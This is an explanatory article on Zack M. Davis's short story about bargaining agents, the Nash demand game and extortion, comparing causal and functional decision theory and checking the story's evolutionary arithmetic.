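# "Funk-tunul's Legacy": Zack M. Davis's story about extortion and commitment

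## What happens in the story?

*Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* is a short story by Zack M. Davis about bargaining. It takes about four minutes to read and was published on 24 December 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum for essays about reasoning and decision-making. The characters are simple agents who meet in pairs, divide a fixed sum and leave more offspring the more they earn. The conflict begins when some of them take far more than half. The story draws on a dispute in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Agents who follow one theory lose ground to a lineage named after a rival theory.

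The subtitle is "A traditional folk tale of the rashunuhlist people, as told by Jessica Taylor". Taylor is a real person, and one of her emails gave Davis the idea for the story. "Rashunuhlist" is a phonetic spelling of "rationalist", which here means a member of a social movement, not of the philosophical school opposed to empiricism. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a sympathiser's critique of the movement's decision theory, describes the rationalists as a group devoted to forming beliefs rationally, many of whom live in the San Francisco Bay Area and post on LessWrong.

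### The game and the population

The agents play the Nash demand game. In the story's version, two agents each name a number between 0 and 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent receives the number she named. Otherwise, both receive nothing. For example, two agents who each name 5 get 5 apiece. If one names 9 and the other names 1, they get 9 and 1. If both name 9, neither gets anything.

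This game is well studied because it is about the simplest situation in which a question of fairness can come up. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Alexander and Skyrms describe the same game with players dividing ten dimes, and point out that rationality alone does not settle the split. If Jack demands 90 percent knowing that Jill will demand 10, and Jill demands 10 knowing that Jack will demand 90, neither can do better by changing their own demand. Their demands are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is every other pair that exactly uses up the money. Yet people who play this game in experiments split the money equally, and Alexander and Skyrms say that rational-choice theory cannot explain why. The story therefore assumes that its first agents all name 5 to one another; their rationality doesn't guarantee it, as one reader noted in the comments.

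The players in the story also have more information than usual. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* uses the ordinary rule that each player makes a demand without knowing what the partner will choose. Davis's agents know what to expect from the kind of opponent they have met, and they can announce which number they will name before they name it.

In the story, a higher payoff means more descendants, who behave as their parents did. The model is replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. A type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population. For example, a type that makes up 10 percent of the population and earns 6 where the average is 5 will make up 12 percent a generation later. *Evolution and the Low Road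 to Nash* explains that the same equation also describes people who copy whoever is doing better than they are.

Davis adds "uniform random encounters", which means that agents don't choose whom they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states the assumption precisely: the population is large, and the chance of meeting a given type equals that type's share of the population. If three in ten agents are greedy, then every agent, greedy or not, has three in ten of its meetings with greedy agents.

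Under these rules extreme greed usually fails. Alexander and Skyrms ran the ten-dime game 100,000 times from randomly chosen starting populations. In 62,209 runs everyone ended up demanding half, and in 27,469 the population settled into a mixture of agents demanding 4 and agents demanding 6. Only 38 runs ended in a mixture of 1s and 9s, the split that dominates Davis's story. Unlike Davis's agents, theirs make the same demand of everyone, so an agent who always demands 9 gets nothing from agents who always demand 5. Davis's first population is more accommodating because of its theory of choice.

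### Two theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, taking as given what the act cannot affect. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a follower of CDT asks which physical act of hers causes the best outcome, while a follower of FDT asks which output of her decision procedure does.

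The answers are usually the same. The standard case where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone.

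Under CDT, she should take both boxes, because the predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it out, and in either case the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Under FDT, she should take only the opaque box. The predictor made its forecast by modelling how she decides, so the model very probably produced the same choice she makes now. At 99 percent accuracy, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000.

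Defenders of CDT know these figures and still favor taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that someone who takes one box and finds the million would have done better by taking both. They can also grant that it is rational to make oneself into a one-boxer ahead of time, while holding that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the preparation, saying that a CDT agent would eagerly make a binding promise to take one box if offered the chance before the predictor makes the forecast. They claim that FDT's followers need no such promise.

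In the 2020 survey behind PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 percent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one. Those who favoured one box did not necessarily favour FDT, since an older rival, evidential decision theory, also recommends one box, because taking it is good news about what it contains. FDT's supporters are mainly rationalists. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* opens by observing that many rationalists take the theory very seriously and that academic decision theorists do not. *The Journal of Philosophy* did, however, publish a defence of it, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

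### The ceedeetee and the 9-bots

The story begins with a "humble race of agents" called the ceedeetee, which is the letters CDT read aloud. When two of them meet, each names 5 and receives 5.

Then the 9-bots invade. A 9-bot always names 9, whatever the other agent does. A ceedeetee who meets one treats the 9 as a fact about the world, like the contents of Newcomb's box. Any number above 1 would push the total past 10 and leave her with nothing, so she names 1, which the story calls submitting to the 9-bot. She could defy it by naming a higher number, so that both get nothing, but no ceedeetee ever does, because in that meeting she could only lose the 1 by doing so.

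The choice is sensible for each ceedeetee, but together their choices let the invading 9-bots multiply until only a fifth of the ceedeetee remain. The populations then stay stable because 9-bots now mostly meet other 9-bots, and two 9-bots get nothing from each other.

### Funk-tunul's announcement

A ceedeetee called Funk-tunul ("functional" spelled by ear) is fed up and complains to a fellow agent, Cuhzil ("causal"), that the 9-bots are practising extortion by threatening to destroy the whole sum unless the ceedeetee names 1. Cuhzil thinks nothing can be done, because the 9-bot always names 9 and naming 1 is already the best reply. Besides, the two are in the middle of their own meeting and have not yet named their 5s.

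Funk-tunul says that she is going to name 9.

Cuhzil is outraged, but then she reasons about Funk-tunul as she would about a 9-bot. If Funk-tunul is going to name 9, the most Cuhzil can get is 1, so she names 1. From that day on, Funk-tunul announces 9 to every ceedeetee she meets, and they all protest and then give in.

Funk-tunul, however, still names 1 when she plays 9-bots. This may surprise readers who know the theory she is named after, because Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion in blackmail dilemmas among its advantages. She gives in to the extortionists and starts extorting her own relatives. Davis explains that if she defied the 9-bots, she would behave exactly like one and earn only what everyone else was earning. The small payoffs she gets from 9-bots raise her above the average, so she leaves more descendants than other agents of her time.

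### The descendants change their policy

Those descendants are the funk-tunul agents. They name 5 to one another, as the ceedeetee once did, and 9 to any ceedeetee. As they spread, the ceedeetee dwindle further, and the funk-tunul agents reconsider their founder's habit of submitting to 9-bots.

They consider it as a group. Davis writes that they "did not reason casually", presumably a slip for "causally". While a ceedeetee asks what she should name in this meeting, given what the 9-bot will do, the funk-tunul agents ask what would happen to their whole lineage, and to the 9-bots, if they all submitted or all defied. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this way of thinking with two perfect psychological twins who must each cooperate or defect in separate rooms. A CDT agent defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An FDT agent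 reasons that her twin is thinking the same way and will make the same choice, so she cooperates, because joint cooperation pays each of them $1,000,000 and joint defection pays each $1,000.

The comparison is harder for the funk-tunul agents. An agent that defies a 9-bot gives up a payoff of 1 and deprives the 9-bot of 9, so whether defiance is worthwhile depends on how many of each type there are. The agents then notice that the sums would change if they could arrange to meet one another more often than by chance, and the passage ends in an ellipsis. Davis admitted in a comment that this passage was hand-waving, because the model was not giving the result he needed for the plot. No scene shows a funk-tunul agent defying a 9-bot. The reader learns only that the agents' policy changed, and that afterwards the ceedeetee and the 9-bots declined while the funk-tunul agents grew in number.

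By this point each type has a settled way of treating the others, except for the one choice that the funk-tunul agents have reopened:

| Agent | Names to a ceedeetee | Names to a 9-bot | Names to a funk-tunul agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceedeetee | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9-bot | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Funk-tunul agent | 9 | 1 if submitting, more than 1 if defying | 5 |

### Tim'liss and Graddes

In the last scene, ceedeetee have become rare, and a funk-tunul agent called Tim'liss meets another named Graddes. The name "Tim'liss" comes from timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* gives the theory's slogan, which is to decide as if one were determining the output of the abstract computation one implements, and notes that FDT has since replaced the theory.

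Before either can name a number, Graddes asks why. She says she cannot hate the 9-bots, since they are a simple race and could not do otherwise. But Tim'liss is a cousin, who knows that the split is unfair and that Graddes has no choice except to name 1. "Your lineage is a fork of mine," she says. Davis never says outright that the characters are software, but "fork" is a hint, since programmers use the word for a new version of a program that splits off from an existing one. There are earlier hints too. The agents have "output channels" where people would have faces, and the channels light up with the standard indicators for outrage and betrayal when Funk-tunul betrays Cuhzil.

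Tim'liss's channels settle on a pattern a third of the way from sympathy to contempt. "Don't hate the player," she answers. "Hate life." Then she names 9, and the story ends without giving Graddes's number, but a ceedeetee who expects a 9 names 1.

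## Do the story's numbers work?

The arithmetic in *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* works until the funk-tunul agents reconsider their policy towards the 9-bots. For the plot to make sense, they must then gain by defying the 9-bots, but they lose by the measure Davis uses, average payoff in a generation. A reader proposed a different measure that favours defiance and makes most of the plot work. The payoffs are Davis's. Neither Davis nor the reader gives the thresholds, generation counts or long-run outcomes for the story's agents, but these follow from the story's rules.

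### The invasion and the founder

Let p be the ceedeetees' share of the population, and suppose everyone else is a 9-bot. A ceedeetee gets 5 from another ceedeetee and 1 from a 9-bot, so her average payoff is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. A 9-bot gets 9 from a ceedeetee and nothing from another 9-bot, so its average is 9p.

When the 9-bots first arrive, nearly everyone they meet is a ceedeetee, so they earn almost 9 while the ceedeetee earn almost 5. The 9-bots multiply until the two payoffs are equal. If p is the ceedeetee's share of the population, that happens when 1 + 4p = 9p, or p = 1/5. Everyone then earns 1.8 on average, down from 5 before the invasion. If the 9-bots start as one agent in a hundred, the ceedeetee fall to a quarter of the population in about a dozen generations.

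*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes the same kind of self-correcting balance in the Hawk-Dove game, where aggressive Hawks exploit peaceful Doves but hurt one another. With the paper's payoffs, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves.

Funk-tunul is born into the balanced population. She gets 9 from the fifth of agents who are ceedeetee and 1 from the four-fifths who are 9-bots, which averages 2.6. That is 1.44 times the 1.8 that everyone else earns, which matches the story's claim that she left almost half again as many descendants as the average agent. If she had defied the 9-bots, she would also have earned 1.8 (9 × 1/5).

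### Submit or defy

Now let q be the funk-tunul agents' share and r the 9-bots' share, so that p + q + r = 1. The average payoffs under the two policies are:

| Agent | If funk-tunul agents submit | If funk-tunul agents defy |
|---|---|---|
| Funk-tunul agent | 9p + 5q + r | 9p + 5q |
| 9-bot | 9p + 9q | 9p |
| Ceedeetee | 5p + q + r | 5p + q + r |

A funk-tunul agent gets r more by submitting than by defying, whatever the mixture of the three types, as long as any 9-bots are left.

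The story suggests that the agents could change the result by meeting one another more often. They would then meet fewer 9-bots and lose less by defying them, but they would still lose, because in each meeting with a 9-bot an agent would still get 1 for submitting and 0 for defying.

Davis admitted that this passage was hand-waving. In his comment, written at almost 1:30 a.m., he said he might have made "yet another algebra mistake", though he hadn't, and he offered to make the post more rigorous later if anyone cared.

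### Growth relative to the 9-bots

One reader took the funk-tunul agents to be pursuing a larger share of the population in the long run, rather than a larger payoff in one generation. Defiance lowers their payoff by r, but it lowers the 9-bots' payoff by 9q, and a lineage can increase its share by losing less than its rival. The reader therefore compared the ratio of the two payoffs under each policy and concluded that defiance becomes better once there are enough funk-tunul agents, even if encounters stay random. The reader also suspected that CDT agents with the same goal would behave in the same way.

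The comparison is easy to reconstruct. If the funk-tunul agents submit, they earn (9p + 5q + r)/(9p + 9q) times as much as the 9-bots. If they defy, they earn (9p + 5q)/9p times as much. Cross-multiplying and cancelling shows that defiance gives the higher ratio when

q(9p + 5q) > pr.

If the ceedeetee still make up a fifth of the population, this happens when q reaches about 7 percent. In the story they should already have shrunk by then, because every funk-tunul gain under submission comes out of their share. Two ceedeetee split 10 as 5 and 5, and a funk-tunul agent and a ceedeetee split it as 9 and 1, so the two lineages together earn the same total either way. The 9-bots also collect 9 from members of either lineage, so the 9-bots' share of the population stays at four-fifths. With the smaller ceedeetee share, the threshold is still about 7 percent.

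The table below shows populations on either side of it. In both, 80 percent of agents are 9-bots and the rest are ceedeetee and funk-tunul agents.

| Funk-tunul share | Policy | Funk-tunul payoff | 9-bot payoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Submit | 2.52 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| 2% | Defy | 1.72 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 10% | Submit | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 10% | Defy | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.56 |

The reader's measure leaves out the ceedeetee, who are also competitors. At these population shares, a defiant funk-tunul agent earns exactly what a ceedeetee earns, so the lineage stops gaining on them for one generation. Measuring growth in the lineage's share of the whole population accounts for this and raises the threshold only to about 8 percent.

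### The long run

A policy that wins one generation might still be a bad one to keep. Here, though, the long run favours defiance even more strongly.

Suppose the funk-tunul agents submit forever. They always earn 4(p + q) more than the ceedeetee and eventually replace them. But once no ceedeetee are left to extort, funk-tunul agents behave as the ceedeetee did, naming 5 to one another and 1 to 9-bots. The population ends up with one-fifth funk-tunul agents and four-fifths 9-bots, all earning 1.8. The heroine's descendants are then no better off than the ceedeetee were when she was born.

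If the funk-tunul agents defy, they earn 5q more than the 9-bots in every generation. They also outgrow the ceedeetee as soon as the 9-bots' share drops below four-fifths, which happens after one generation of defiance. In the end only funk-tunul agents remain, and everyone earns 5 again.

If funk-tunul agents start as one agent in a thousand and all submit, they pass 8 percent of the population in the thirteenth generation. If they then switch to defiance, they reach about 98 percent after eight more generations, and the 9-bots are below 1 percent. The ceedeetee recover for a while, from about 12 percent of the population to 17, because they benefit from the 9-bots' decline without sacrificing anything to cause it. After that they dwindle, as in the story.

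The founder didn't have to submit, either. A lineage that defied from the beginning would also win under these rules, but very slowly. At 1 percent of the population, defiant agents would increase their share by about 2 percent in a generation, compared with 42 percent if they submitted. Submitting first and defying later is a good plan for a lineage small enough to die out by chance.

### The free-rider problem

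All of this assumes that the funk-tunul agents switch together. Suppose they make up 10 percent of a population in which another 10 percent are ceedeetee, and one funk-tunul agent keeps naming 1 against 9-bots while the others defy. She earns 2.2 and the others earn 1.4, because she benefits as much as they do from the damage their defiance does to the 9-bots and also keeps the 1s that they give up.

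If her children inherit the habit, submitters will spread within the lineage as long as there are 9-bots to submit to. Defiance is a collective good because everyone in the lineage gains when the 9-bots disappear, but each agent does better by leaving the defiance to others. Selection acts on how much each type earns, so it favours submitters even though a lineage of only submitters never gets rid of the 9-bots.

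The plan can survive submitters if they start out rare, because the 9-bots can die out before submitters become common. Once the 9-bots are gone, submitters and defiers both earn 5, so selection does nothing to preserve defiance. If submitters then drift above five-ninths of the population, a new 9-bot earns more than 5 on average and the invasion can start again.

The story's answer is that the descendants reason about their policy as a group. That may be a good answer for agents who all choose alike, but replicator dynamics alone gives no reason to expect them to keep choosing alike.

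### Agents who always name 5

Another reader argued that the ceedeetee could have avoided the predicament by committing to name 5 to everyone, because the 9-bots would then never get anything and would soon die out.

This is correct if those are the only two types. Agents who always name 5 get 5 from one another, while 9-bots get 0 from everybody. If every ceedeetee adopted the policy at the same moment, the 9-bots would be gone in one generation under the story's rule for reproduction.

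A single agent who always names 5 does badly. In the population of one-fifth ceedeetee and four-fifths 9-bots, she gets 5 from the ceedeetee and nothing from the 9-bots, for an average of 1. Everyone else averages 1.8, so her type shrinks, with little effect on the 9-bots. In general, agents who always name 5 outgrow the 9-bots only when there are more than four of them for every five ceedeetee, and even then the ceedeetee outgrow both.

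Ellingsen's economics paper *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997) models almost exactly this contest. "Obstinate" agents, whose demands never change, face "sophisticated" agents, who adapt to the demand they expect. In the story, 9-bots and agents who always name 5 are obstinate, and ceedeetee are sophisticated. When the size of the sum is certain, evolution in Ellingsen's model favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. When the size is uncertain enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones. An earlier version of the paper (Ellingsen 1995) gives the reason as "flexibility attracts greediness".

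Ellingsen's result supports the reader's proposal, but only if enough agents insist on half. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) explain in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* that the stable populations are those in which more than half of the agents obstinately demand half and the rest are sophisticated. They add that in simulations by another economist, Carpenter, the population settled there only with a minimum fraction of these obstinate agents. The corresponding figure for the story is four-ninths. With fewer than that, a 9-bot meets enough ceedeetee to earn more than 5. Ellingsen's figure is slightly higher because greedy agents in that model can demand the entire sum.

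Dawid and Dermietzel then tested whether the equal split lasts when agents occasionally change strategy at random. They simulated 100 agents playing a slight variation of the Nash demand game over 50,000 periods. Agents copied successful strategies but adopted a random one 1 percent of the time. With only obstinate strategies available, nearly all agents soon demanded half and kept doing so. When the researchers added an adaptable strategy like the ceedeetee's, the population repeatedly went through stretches of disagreement and unequal demands. Submitters pose this danger to the funk-tunul agents because agents who would give in to greedy ones do no worse while greedy agents are absent, and so can become common.

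### Meeting one's own kind

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found that non-random encounters, which the story mentions, can make a large difference to fairness. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, he uses the same game, with fixed strategies competing for a cake that represents reproductive success.

Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, analyzes a version with three strategies: Modest agents demand a third, Fair agents demand half and Greedy agents demand two-thirds. If agents meet at random, the population can become either all Fair or half Modest and half Greedy. The mixed population resembles the balance between ceedeetee and 9-bots, and a rare Fair agent does no better in it than a rare agent who always names 5 does in the story. The Fair agent earns a quarter of a cake on average, while everyone else earns a third.

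Skyrms then lets agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, to a degree set by a number e. The probability of meeting any other type falls to (1 − e) times that type's share of the population, and the probability of meeting one's own type rises to make up the difference. At e = 1/5, the unequal mixture would contain five Modest agents for every three Greedy ones. It is no longer stable, because a rare Fair agent entering it would earn 0.35 of a cake while the others earn 0.33. The population becomes entirely Fair from any starting point that includes some Fair agents.

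The same amount of clustering wouldn't be enough for an agent who always names 5 to succeed in the story. With e = 1/5, the population would balance with ceedeetee at 45 percent instead of 20, and everyone would earn 3.24. An agent who always named 5 would earn only 2.8. In Skyrms's model, Fair agents gain an advantage by meeting their own kind because Modest agents demand only a third even from one another. Ceedeetee already name 5 to each other, so they get the same benefit from clustering, and they still collect 1 from every 9-bot they meet.

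By defying the 9-bots, the funk-tunul agents would lose (1 − e)r instead of r, so defiance would still be a sacrifice within a generation. But clustering hurts the 9-bots directly, because they waste more of their meetings on one another. If e reached 4/9, a 9-bot arriving among ceedeetee agents would earn no more than they did, and the invasion would fail even though every ceedeetee agent submitted. Davis was right that the calculations change when encounters aren't random, but the change makes defiance less necessary and never makes it profitable in itself.

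Agents might come to meet their own kind by interacting with the same neighbours each generation. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each divided ten dimes with the eight players around her and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of trials, usually in about 16 generations. When each player got new random neighbours every generation, the figure fell to about 70 percent, which shows that the fixed neighbourhoods were responsible. These players also had fixed demands, so the experiment doesn't show what adaptable agents like the ceedeetee would do on a grid.

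Agents may also choose whom they meet. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, object that Greedy agents looking for the best partners would seek out Modest ones and avoid each other, and suspect that this would make an unequal population more likely. In the story, the 9-bots and the funk-tunul agents would seek out ceedeetee, from whom they get 9 at every meeting. The ceedeetee would prefer to meet one another, and a reader asked why they couldn't do only that once the story had dropped random encounters. If they could, they would get 5 each again, and neither the 9-bots nor Funk-tunul's descendants would have anyone to extort.

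## Does Funk-tunul win by a better decision theory or by committing first?

Davis named Funk-tunul after functional decision theory (FDT), but she gets rich by announcing a 9 before her partner names a number, and a causal decision theorist who thought of it would do the same. FDT could matter only when her descendants decide whether to give up a payoff of 1 to hurt a 9-bot, and whether it makes a difference even then depends on what they want.

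### Announcing a 9

One player choosing 9 and the other choosing 1 is an equilibrium, like Jack and Jill's demands for 90 and 10 percent. Funk-tunul therefore only has to announce her 9 first and convince Cuhzil that she will stick to it, which takes no special decision theory.

A reader of *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* objected that Funk-tunul wins by being cleverer at manipulating other ceedeetee. The best reply is that Davis doesn't clearly claim otherwise. He still calls her a ceedeetee when she makes the announcement, and credits only her descendants with a different way of reasoning. The same reader added that the trick should have been old by then, because earlier ceedeetee would have tried it until the population found a defence. This objection is harder to answer, and Davis doesn't address it in the story.

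The reader who wanted the ceedeetee to commit to naming 5 imagined a ceedeetee called Schelling. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up her freedom to concede, provided the other side learns of it in time. The other side must then accept her terms or get nothing. Dawid and Dermietzel similarly read Ellingsen's contest between obstinate and adaptable agents as a simplified picture of bargainers who have committed themselves to different degrees, such as unions and managers who make public statements of varying strength before they negotiate.

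The 9-bots are committed by nature, but Funk-tunul could still back down, so her commitment is weaker. If Cuhzil had answered that she would name 5 regardless, and Funk-tunul had believed her, Funk-tunul's best number would have been 5. Cuhzil loses because she treats Funk-tunul's announcement as a fact and doesn't make one of her own.

FDT may explain why the funk-tunul agents don't play this trick on one another. If the quicker speaker always took 9, they would still average only 5, and they would get nothing whenever two of them spoke at once. An agent who expects her partner to reason as she does can see that they gain nothing by racing. A CDT agent who can speak first has no such reason to hold back.

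The reader who called Funk-tunul a clever manipulator also doubted that two ceedeetee would settle on 5. One might intimidate a second into naming 4, the second might do the same to a third, and the third to the first. The reader thought that this would destroy the 9-bots. But uneven splits average 5 as long as the two numbers add up to 10, so they don't affect the invasion. The 9-bots do worse only if ceedeetee misjudge them. If ceedeetee still average 5 with one another, they would have to name more than 1 in over four of every nine meetings with 9-bots to keep them out.

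### Acausal or just long-term?

The same reader called the descendants' reasoning long-termist rather than acausal. Acausal reasoning takes account of choices that are correlated with one's own but not caused by it. In the reader's view, a ceedeetee who cared about fitness could see through ordinary causal reasoning that every 9 she hands over leads to more 9-bots.

Under the story's rules, a lineage's share of the next generation equals its share of the population's total earnings. When a funk-tunul agent submits to a 9-bot, the meeting adds 1 to her lineage's earnings and 10 to the population's. Submitting therefore lowers her lineage's share if the lineage earns more than a tenth of the total from all other meetings. When 9-bots are four-fifths of the population, this happens once the lineage exceeds about 8 percent of the population, the same threshold found earlier for the whole lineage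 switching together.

So a CDT agent who cares about her lineage's share will defy a 9-bot in a single meeting because of what that act alone causes. She needn't assume that her cousins will do the same. If she cares only about her own children, she submits under CDT and leaves the sacrifice to her cousins, because her own earnings are a negligible part of the total. Under FDT she reasons that they will all choose alike, so her children's share rises and falls with the lineage's, and she defies.

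| What the agent wants | Choice under CDT | Choice under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The highest payoff in this generation | Submit | Submit |
| The largest share of the next generation for her own children | Submit | Defy above the threshold |
| The largest share of the next generation for her lineage | Defy above the threshold | Defy above the threshold |

The decision theory matters only in the middle row, where the agents face the psychological-twin dilemma again. Davis writes that the descendants reconsidered their "collective predicament", which sounds more like the last row. If that is what they care about, the reader is right. The ceedeetee still earned a fifth of the total when they were a fifth of the population, so they too would have defied the 9-bots if they had wanted their lineage to grow, but they fail because they care about the points in each meeting.

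### Agents in disguise

Another reader asked how a ceedeetee knows what kind of opponent she has met, and what stops her from disguising herself. The story's only answer is its premise that agents can tell. Ellingsen's model has the same gap. Dawid and Dermietzel note that it relies on some kind of truthful communication between the agents without describing how that works.

The gap matters because hiding the agents' types can reverse the ranking of the theories. The reader cited LessWrong user cousin_it's variant of a puzzle called 2TDT-1CDT. In the basic puzzle, two agents follow timeless decision theory and one follows CDT. All three know this, but nobody knows who is who. Two of them, chosen at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma.

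With the twin dilemma's payoffs, a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and her partner gets nothing. Each timeless agent has an even chance of meeting the other timeless agent or the CDT agent. If both timeless agents cooperate, each averages $500,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000 whenever she plays. She doesn't want to become a timeless agent, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that every agent should want to adopt timeless decision theory. One answer is that she profits because the others don't know she is different, not because she uses CDT. Anything that always defected, even a rock with "defect" painted on it, would earn as much if the others couldn't recognise it.

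Letting agents read each other's code doesn't always solve the problem either. The LessWrong post *Decision Theory Paradox* describes a three-agent prisoner's dilemma with open source code in which timeless agents let CDT agents exploit them.

In Davis's story, a ceedeetee who passed for a funk-tunul agent would get 5 instead of 1 from funk-tunul agents. She would gain even more by passing for a 9-bot, because every ceedeetee would then name 1 to her. Funk-tunul does more or less the same thing, but openly.

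### Refusing blackmail

FDT's supporters claim that it resists extortion, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue this with an example called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, sends the victim a letter and publishes the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

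A CDT agent holding the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. An FDT agent compares the policies of paying and refusing. If her policy is to pay, the blackmailer predicts that and she loses $1,000, but if it is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts that too and never starts the program. She therefore refuses, even while holding the letter.

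The argument survives some error. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser 0.09 percent of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. At 0.11 percent it costs $1,100 and FDT says to pay. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011 percent, evidently a slip.)

The case for refusing blackmail depends on the blackmailer predicting the refusal. A 9-bot predicts nothing and names 9 to everyone, so the funk-tunul agents' policy can't change what it names in the current meeting. Refusing helps only by reducing the number of 9-bots later. Selection has some of the same effect as the blackmailer's prediction, since 9-bots are common only where others submit to them, but it acts over generations, and the agent who refuses today gains nothing by it.

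The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the argument for refusing even when the blackmailer can predict your response. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer whose predictions are highly reliable but fallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane to refuse on the grounds that refusers rarely get blackmailed: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. In his view, they do better if we count how rarely they are blackmailed, but much worse if we compare only people who have already been blackmailed.

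A commenter replied that FDT does pay when the demand is small enough for the blackmailer's error rate. By the arithmetic above, an agent facing a $1,000,000 loss refuses to pay $1 only if blackmailers target refusers less than once in a million times. Schwarz answered that such a blackmailer is possible, and that FDT would still give the wrong advice about her. The commenter's point makes the case rarer but doesn't rule it out. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a starker case, in which a nearly infallible predictor has left a live bomb in one of two transparent boxes because it expected you to take the other. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb.

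Schwarz also proposes making agents resist blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what they care about. A proud CDT agent who would rather ruin her blackmailer than pay also deters blackmailers. In the last row of the table above, CDT agents who care about their lineage likewise defy 9-bots without FDT. The commenter objected that this blurs the difference between goals and strategies, and leaves no standard for judging decision theories. The objection is fair if the aim is to test decision theories, but it matters less for Davis's agents, because evolution can shape what they want as easily as how they reason.

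As in Newcomb's problem, much of the dispute is about when an agent should count as having committed herself. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a CDT agent would pay for a chance to bind herself in advance to refuse. They disagree with Schwarz about whether she should still refuse if she never had that chance.

### Giving way to a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that bears on whether an agent should yield to something that can't respond to her. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a third button, Nuke, makes both players lose 100. One player can threaten to press it unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect herself. Yudkowsky argues that nobody would bother to threaten a rock, so a rational agent should not build in a capacity to give in to threats, which would leave her worse off than a rock in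 dealing with them.

The poster answers that nuking the occasional rock could be worthwhile, since it keeps other victims convinced that surrender is their best option. An extorter who has settled on this policy is as immovable as a rock, which raises the question of whether the victim should still refuse and get them both nuked.

One commenter on *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* replied that it depends on where such opponents come from. Some became extorters because they predicted that their victims would yield, and a policy of refusing would have prevented that. Others are extorters by nature and would exist whatever the policy. With the payoffs the commenter chose, refusing is better unless natural extorters make up more than about 7 percent of the opponents one might meet. In Davis's story, 9-bots can make up four-fifths of the population, and Graddes in effect classes them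 as natural extorters by saying that they could not do otherwise.

Another commenter pointed to an existing proposal to yield only some of the time, so that extorters average less than they would by cooperating. In Davis's game, an agent following it would name 1 to a 9-bot slightly less than five times in nine, so the bot would average just under 5. If all the ceedeetee did this, they would outgrow the 9-bots in any mixture of the two and still collect more than half of the 1s they would get by always yielding. But an agent would still lose a payoff of 1 each time she refused, so a ceedeetee who cares only about the current meeting wouldn't adopt the policy.

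*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses almost the same game to show that no agent does best against every opponent. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family that includes FDT.) Any agent X can play against a rock with $9 painted on it. If X always names 1 to the rock, the rock gets 9 from X, while a copy of X can average at most 5 against X. If X sometimes names more than 1 to the rock, X averages less than 1 against it, whereas a rock marked $1 would get 1.

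Some commenters objected that the first half of the argument is unfair to LDT, because an LDT agent might yield to a natural rock but not to someone who had turned herself into one. The payoff would then depend on how a player came to name 9 as well as on the number itself. This distinction fits the story, where Funk-tunul has made herself into a $9 rock. Her tactic works on ceedeetee because they ask only what she is going to name, and it would fail against an FDT agent who asked why.

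### Is naming 9 extortion?

Funk-tunul accuses the 9-bots of extortion, but the word fits her better. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion as threatening to leave someone worse off than under a default option unless they hand something over. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too. In trade, both sides end up better off than under the default. The payoffs can be identical in the two cases, so the choice of default determines which one it is. The essay describes the default as a vague notion, and suggests defining it as what an agent would do if she were just maximising her own utility.

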